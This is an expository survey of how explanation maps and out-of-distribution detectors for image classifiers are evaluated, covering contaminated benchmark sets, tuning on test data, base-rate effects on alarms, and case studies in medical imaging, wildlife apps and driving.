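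In both scenes, removing objects showed what had caused the classifier's prediction. A map can suggest a cause, but confirming it requires changing the image and running the classifier again. That is easy with a few separate objects but much harder with a lung, where removing a region may create an image unlike any the classifier has seen.

A person using a map must also recognise the shortcut. A hospital's mark in the corner is easy to notice, especially for someone looking for it. But a slight blur across the whole image leaves no single region to highlight, and a viewer who doesn't suspect blur may see nothing wrong. Maps therefore help least with shortcuts nobody has thought of, which are the ones developers most need to find.

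### Do people catch more errors with explanations?

Even a faithful map helps only if people use it. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* also reports a study in which people judged models from their predictions and maps. They relied overwhelmingly on the predicted labels, not the maps. This makes sense for images of birds and dogs, because anyone can see that a label is wrong without knowing which pixels produced it.

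A more favourable result comes from answering questions about documents. *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026) presents a model that marks the parts of a page its answer is based on, and reports that participants reliably told right answers from wrong ones using these marks. In four examples with good explanations, participants worked out the right answer from the marked parts alone 88% of the time and rated their confidence at 6.4 out of 7 on average.

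Success with documents is weak evidence that heatmaps would help people catch a classifier's errors, because answers taken from documents are easier to check. If a model marks the line of an invoice that contains the total, the reader can compare that figure with the model's answer. Most people can't check a diagnosis by looking at a bright patch on an X-ray, and even a radiologist has to judge separately whether the patch shows disease.

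Participants in the document study also said they would double-check answers even when the evidence looked strong. The paper counts this as a sign that the explanations don't encourage blind trust. But people who say this may still stop checking after a hundred correct answers in a row. Measuring over-trust requires comparing how often people accept wrong answers with and without explanations.

Suppose a classifier gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones. The figures below are invented.

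| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 60 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 72 of 100 |
| With explanations | 76 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80 of 100 |

With explanations, people make more correct decisions because they accept more right answers, but they also accept twice as many wrong ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If accepting a wrong answer is five times as bad as rejecting a right one, the weighted total of mistakes rises from 60 to 84. A study therefore has to report the two acceptance rates separately.

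## Do benchmark results hold in use?

Researchers test OOD detectors on sets of images they assemble in advance. A detector in a clinic or a car has to handle whatever images arrive, usually without labels. Published results are a poor guide to its performance if the test sets contain the wrong images, if researchers used those images to choose the detector's settings, or if unfamiliar images are much rarer in use than in the test sets.

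### Known classes in OOD test sets

*In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) checked 400 random images from each of the OOD test sets most often used with ImageNet classifiers. It counted images as known if they showed an object from any of ImageNet's thousand classes, even in the background, and it ignored unclear cases.

| Test set | Images showing a known class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
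| Species | 57.0% |
| Vaze and colleagues' "easy" set | 53.4% |
| Vaze and colleagues' "hard" set | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of the overlap between the out-of-distribution test sets and ImageNet comes from their categories. For example, Places has a category for hayfields, and ImageNet has a class for hay. Other test images include objects from ImageNet classes by accident, such as a zebra among the striped textures or a plate beside a table knife.

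If an out-of-distribution test set contains images of known classes, even a perfect detector will have a measured error rate above zero. Suppose 57% of the test set shows known classes, and the detector accepts 95% of known-class images and rejects every unknown one. It accepts 0.57 × 0.95 = 54% of the test set, so its measured FPR95 is 54% instead of zero.

The overlap can also penalise better classifiers. One test photograph showed a flying fox, an unknown class, with oranges in the background. A vision transformer recognised the oranges with high confidence, which counted as a mistake, while a weaker ResNet-50's low-confidence prediction of "squirrel monkey" counted as a success.

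When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed images containing known objects from Species, the transformer's FPR95 fell by about 26 percentage points with the MSP and 33 with Mahalanobis distance. On Places it fell by about 20 points with the MSP and 26 with Mahalanobis distance. These images had therefore made both scores look worse and understated the advantage of Mahalanobis distance. The low AUROCs that Vaze and colleagues reported for their easy and hard sets probably also understate how well their classifiers detected unknown classes.

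### What the cleaned sets changed

Bitterwolf and colleagues then built NINCO, a set of 5,879 images in 64 unknown classes. They inspected every image themselves and removed any that showed even part of a known object. On a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, Mahalanobis distance and ViM clearly beat the MSP, while nearest-neighbour distance did much worse. Mahalanobis distance on this transformer was the best detector they tested, but on other networks it often did worse than other scores.

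The detector's average also hid large differences between classes. It accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, 84% of doughnuts and 69% of plates of spaghetti bolognese. The classifier often mistook the fur seals for sea lions, the doughnuts for bagels and the bolognese for carbonara. A transformer trained to classify ImageNet-21K, which has a class for fur seals, recognised 92% of the same fur seals, so the photographs contain the information needed to tell fur seals from sea lions.

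Seventeen further tests used simple synthetic images, including plain black, white and grey ones like those from a broken or covered camera. On a pretrained ConvNeXt, ViM and Mahalanobis distance accepted every black, white and grey image, while the MSP accepted none. Both distance-based scores failed several of the 17 tests on at least 21 of the 26 networks. A developer who chose a detector by its results on natural photographs could therefore get one that fails to flag images from a broken camera.

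*ImageNet-OOD* removes a different problem. Many OOD sets come from sources other than ImageNet, so a detector can succeed by picking up differences in style instead of new classes. The researchers selected 31,807 images in 637 classes from ImageNet-21K, which shares its collection process with ImageNet. They excluded all living things because the category tree classifies them inconsistently. They also excluded classes that people can't reliably tell apart, such as violas and violins.

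The table gives average AUROCs for 13 convolutional networks. The first two columns measure how well each method separates ordinary ImageNet images from images of unknown classes. The last column measures how well it separates right answers from all wrong ones, including those on unknown classes. ASH-B simplifies a network's features before scoring them.

| Score | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD | Right against wrong, with ImageNet-OOD |
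|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.846 | 0.798 | 0.869 |
| Maximum logit | 0.879 | 0.805 | 0.841 |
| ViM | 0.889 | 0.798 | 0.825 |
| ASH-B | 0.901 | 0.795 | 0.810 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.760 | 0.648 | 0.659 |

On OpenImage-O, ASH-B beats the maximum softmax probability (MSP) by 5.5 points. On *ImageNet-OOD*, none of the eight alternatives beats the MSP by even one point, and the MSP is the best of the nine scores at separating right answers from wrong ones. The maximum logit ranks the unknown images almost exactly as the MSP does. Its small lead over the MSP comes from giving higher scores to ImageNet images that the classifier got wrong, which improves its result on the usual test because those images count as in-distribution.

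Some detectors are sensitive to changes in an image's appearance. When researchers zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, the classifier still identified it correctly with 98% confidence. But the photograph's score from the ViM detector, which had been higher than those of 99% of the unknown images, was now higher than those of only 62%.

The two cleaned sets seem to disagree about ViM, but their results come from different networks. The strongest NINCO results come from networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, whereas the networks in the table were trained only on ImageNet. NINCO also takes most of its images from sources other than ImageNet, so some differences in style may remain. Bitterwolf and colleagues found no substantial difference in results between the NINCO classes that pretraining covered and the others, which suggests that pretraining didn't help simply by covering some of the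 "unknown" classes. A ranking of detectors from either set may not hold for a different kind of network.

### Settings chosen on OOD images

Many detectors have settings, such as ODIN's temperature or the number of directions in ViM. If researchers tune these settings on OOD images from the test collection, the result shows how well the detector works when its developer already knows what kinds of OOD images it will encounter.

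Suppose a detector has one setting with two possible values. The first gives an FPR95 of 30% on textures and 60% on animals, and the second gives 50% and 40%. Choosing the better value for each collection gives 30% and 40%, an average of 35%. A developer who doesn't know which kind of image the detector will receive must use one value for both, and either value averages 45%, ten points worse than choosing separately.

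It is hard to say how much this inflates published results. ODIN's developers reported that the choice of tuning images hardly mattered, but the consistency check that Kalita and Singh tested on noisy images helped little without examples of the same noise. Gains shrink on *ImageNet-OOD*, as one would expect if researchers had fitted their methods to older test sets. However, the new images also contain less covariate shift, which could by itself explain the smaller gains.

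Shin and Kim avoided the problem in CANARY by choosing every setting from ID images. Researchers can still favour a method, even one with no settings, because it happens to do well on a familiar benchmark. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend publishing results for each unknown class, since an improvement on most classes is better evidence than an improvement in the average.

### When unknown images are rare

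Test sets often contain thousands of OOD images, but a deployed system may see few. Suppose 1% of 10,000 incoming images show unknown classes, and a detector accepts 95% of familiar images and 60% of unknown ones (an FPR95 of 60%). It would flag 40 unknown images and 495 familiar ones. An FPR95 of 60% is realistic for near OOD, since Li, Lu and colleagues measured averages above 60% for common confidence scores on ImageNet classifiers.

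| Images | Number | Accepted | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known classes | 9,900 | 9,405 | 495 |
| Unknown classes | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,465 | 535 |

Only 40 of the 535 alarms are real, or about one in 13. If half of the images showed unknown classes, the same detector would raise 2,250 alarms, 2,000 of them real. Its AUROC and FPR95 would be the same in both cases because neither depends on how common unknown images are.

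The detector is still useful for finding unknown classes. A person who checks the 535 images it flags would find 40 from unknown classes, compared with about five in 535 images chosen at random. But checking those 535 images reduces the share of unknown images among those the system accepts only from 1% to 0.63%.

Even a detector that caught all 100 unknown images at the same threshold would raise 595 alarms, and 83% of them would still be false. For half of the alarms to be real while catching 40 unknown images, the detector could reject only 40 of the 9,900 familiar ones, or 0.4%. FPR95 does not measure how many unknown images a detector would catch at that false-alarm rate.

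Some of the 495 false alarms may be useful, because the classifier may have misclassified those images. If the classifier gets 5% of familiar images wrong, it makes about 495 mistakes on them, five times the number of unknown images. How useful the false alarms are depends on how many of those mistakes the detector flags.

### Setting a threshold without OOD examples

A developer with no out-of-distribution (OOD) images can still set a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, because this requires only the scores of a sample of familiar images. This sets the rate of false alarms in advance, but not the rate of missed OOD images. The developer would have to know or assume what OOD images look like to choose a threshold that lets through at most 10% of them.

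Even the false-alarm rate is uncertain with a small sample. Of 250 familiar images, about 12 fall below the threshold, and the rate in use could easily be anywhere from about 2% to 8%. For the 9,900 familiar images in the example, that means roughly 220 to 770 false alarms. A stricter threshold that rejects 1% would depend on only two or three of the 250 images.

The acceptance rate can also change when familiar classes look different. In Müller and colleagues' tests on wildlife camera images, a nearest-neighbour detector set to accept 95% of in-distribution images typically accepted only 37% of images from new locations, although every animal belonged to a known class.

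Labelled ID images allow a stronger guarantee if the aim is to limit errors on known classes. Suppose a developer wants to be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of accepted answers are wrong. If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of 59 right answers in a row would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. A threshold chosen beforehand therefore passes if the classifier makes no errors on 59 accepted calibration images, or one error on 93. A developer who tries several thresholds must apply a stricter test to each, because every extra attempt raises the chance that one passes by luck.

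*ShiftGuard* uses a bound of this kind to compare confidence with feature distance. Adding a signal made the guarantee harder to obtain. With 250 calibration images, a combination of confidence, entropy and distance could not certify an error rate of 5%. With 500, it could, but the system gave answers for substantially fewer images than it did with confidence-based scores.

Despite the paper's name, its tests used only ordinary images. The guarantee holds for images from the same source as the calibration set, so it doesn't cover unknown classes or images from a new camera. A developer also can't learn how many unknown images get through by counting alarms, because the missed images don't raise any. People would have to check a random sample of accepted images. In the example, a sample of 500 would contain about three of the 60 missed images, too few for a precise estimate.

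### Medical images

*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022), an early comparison, tested nine scores on six types of medical imaging, at resolutions from 28 × 28 to 512 × 512 pixels. The scores included the MSP, DOCTOR, dropout, an ensemble, the Trust Score and ConfidNet. None of the others consistently beat the MSP at finding errors, a result that later studies have repeated. Methods that improved calibration or the handling of OOD inputs did not necessarily improve error detection.

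*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* tested ordinary images, so it doesn't cover a change of hospital or scanner. Steinmetz, Frouin and colleagues addressed such changes in a 2026 preprint, *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification under Realistic Distribution Shifts*. According to Kalita and Singh, that benchmark found that no single score was best across settings. This supports the MSP less strongly than the results of Jaeger and colleagues, who found a softmax baseline best overall on a mix of medical and everyday images.

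Abstaining on low-confidence images can fail under covariate shift, when the images differ from those in the training data. *Avoiding Catastrophic Referral Failures In Medical Images Under Domain Shift* reports this failure in leading classifiers for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, and in Bayesian neural networks, which represent uncertainty about their weights.

*Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* tested a classifier of gastrointestinal images under distribution shift. The classifier detected only 41.7% of diseased cases but correctly cleared 87.4% of healthy ones, an average of 64.6%. When it abstained on all but the most confident quarter of cases, the average rose to 79.8%. Doctors would have to review the other three quarters, and the system would still make many mistakes on the cases it kept.

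Correcting the probabilities didn't solve this problem. Adjusting the temperature on images from the shifted data reduced the calibration error from 0.172 to 0.036, but the classifier's AUROC for telling diseased from healthy cases stayed at 0.723. The paper recommends using validation images from the place where the system will operate to choose how many cases it should answer. That requires labelled images, which a hospital may not have when it starts using the system.

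#### Monitoring batches of images

A hospital can also check whether its images as a group have changed. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* simulated changes in the quality of retinal images and in the patients' sex, ethnicity and other illnesses, then tested detection methods on batches of 10 to 500 images. The best method trained a classifier to tell the original images from the new ones. If such a classifier does better than chance on images it hasn't seen, the two groups differ.

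Scores from a batch of images can reveal a shift that is too small to detect in single images. If a shift moves every image's score by 0.2 standard deviations, the AUROC for single images is about 0.56, close to guessing. But the average of 500 scores varies by only 0.045 standard deviations, so the same shift is more than four times the normal variation.

A batch alarm can prompt the hospital to label a sample of new images and measure the classifier's accuracy directly. It also avoids part of the base-rate problem, because the hospital investigates once per batch instead of once per flagged image. However, the alarm doesn't identify which answers to reject, and it may respond to a change in the patients' sex or age that doesn't affect accuracy. It may also miss a few unknown images in a large batch.

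### Wildlife photographs

Species identification apps receive selfies, landscapes and photos of species that the classifier never learned. In *COOD*, Hogeweg, Gangireddy and colleagues combined 19 scores to detect such images. The scores included the MSP, distances to the nearest training images, and the distance in the biological tree between the classifier's answer and the answer suggested by the image's nearest neighbours. They trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to use these scores to separate correct answers on known species from everything else.

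One study tested detectors on photographs that members of the public had taken in the field. One classifier covered 972 kinds of vertebrate found in Norway and was right 86.3% of the time. The table gives the share of each group that a detector flagged while rejecting 1% of the classifier's correct answers.

| Images | MSP | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Known species, confident and badly wrong | 8.1% | 15.1% |
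| Known species, other wrong answers | 35.3% | 36.3% |
| Vertebrates not found in Norway | 28.7% | 65.7% |
| Other Norwegian organisms | 57.7% | 91.3% |
| Objects and scenes without organisms | 55.3% | 94.6% |

The combined score was much better at detecting unfamiliar images, including near-OOD images, but barely better at detecting most ordinary errors. On a classifier of 8,142 species with an accuracy of about 60%, neither score flagged any of the confident answers that were badly wrong, meaning that the predicted species was not closely related to the true one.

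The rates for the Norwegian classifier can be applied to 10,000 photographs of which 1% show a vertebrate from outside Norway.

| Flagged images | MSP | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Known species, right answer | 85 | 85 |
| Known species, wrong answer | 284 | 341 |
| Unknown species | 29 | 66 |
| Total | 398 | 492 |

Only 13% of the combined score's alarms are for new species, but 83% are for wrong answers, because most of the rest are for known species that the classifier misidentified. The score still misses about 1,000 wrong answers on known species.

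These figures probably overstate performance on unknown species, because the random forest, like POSCOD, learned from OOD images from the same collections as the test images. Hogeweg and colleagues regard the need for OOD data as a slight disadvantage. It is a small problem for selfies, which an app already receives in large numbers, but a larger one for a species that nobody expected in Norway.

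### Driving

Night, rain, snow and fog change how familiar objects look to a car's camera. *Scoring-Rule Dependence and Sign Instability in Vision–Language Covariate-Shift Monitoring for Camera Sensors* tested whether scores from vision-language models detect these changes. The table gives AUROCs for two collections of driving images, BDD and Boreas. "Best match" is the similarity between an image and the closest text description. The second score passes the similarities through a softmax, and the third adds descriptions that shouldn't fit.

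| Condition | Best match | Softmax | Added descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD, night | 0.534 | 0.569 | 0.348 |
| BDD, rain | 0.611 | 0.552 | 0.471 |
| BDD, snow | 0.547 | 0.477 | 0.394 |
| BDD, fog | 0.501 | 0.520 | 0.417 |
| Boreas, winter | 0.823 | 0.611 | 0.201 |
| Boreas, evening | 0.249 | 0.411 | 0.348 |

Most results on BDD are close to 0.5, so the scores barely detect the conditions. The Boreas results are more worrying because the best-match score detects winter well but ranks evening images as more familiar than ordinary ones. Reversing the score would raise the evening result to 0.751 but lower the winter result to 0.177. A developer who tested only winter images would choose a rule that fails in the evening.

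Other detectors may do better. On PUG, a separate image set, the best-match score had an AUROC of 0.50 for covariate shift, while Mahalanobis distance on a ResNet-50 reached 0.88. All of these figures measure how well a score detects changed conditions, not how well it detects the classifier's mistakes.

### Stored images and daily use

The medical, wildlife and driving figures above come from stored images. Some are close to what a system would receive in use, but researchers chose which images to include and calculated the results afterwards.

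*A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation* comes closer to daily use because it concerns a model that a cancer hospital had already deployed. The model outlines the liver on CT scans rather than classifying images. The researchers tested OOD methods retrospectively on scans from routine care. They started with 17,911 scans from 919 patients and excluded those that were not labelled as liver scans, ran in the wrong direction, were not diagnostic or showed only part of the liver. From the remaining 1,890, they sampled one scan for each of 400 patients. They also used scans from 100 patients in an external database.

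This selection makes the cases easier to compare but removes many of the odd inputs a monitor might have to catch. Unless the hospital's software filters out the same scans before they reach the model, the model will receive more of these odd inputs in use than in testing.

In a trial in daily use, researchers would also have to record which alarms staff act on. If only one alarm in 13 is real, staff may learn to dismiss them, and the monitor would then prevent fewer errors than it detects. Researchers would need to check a sample of the images that raised no alarm as well.
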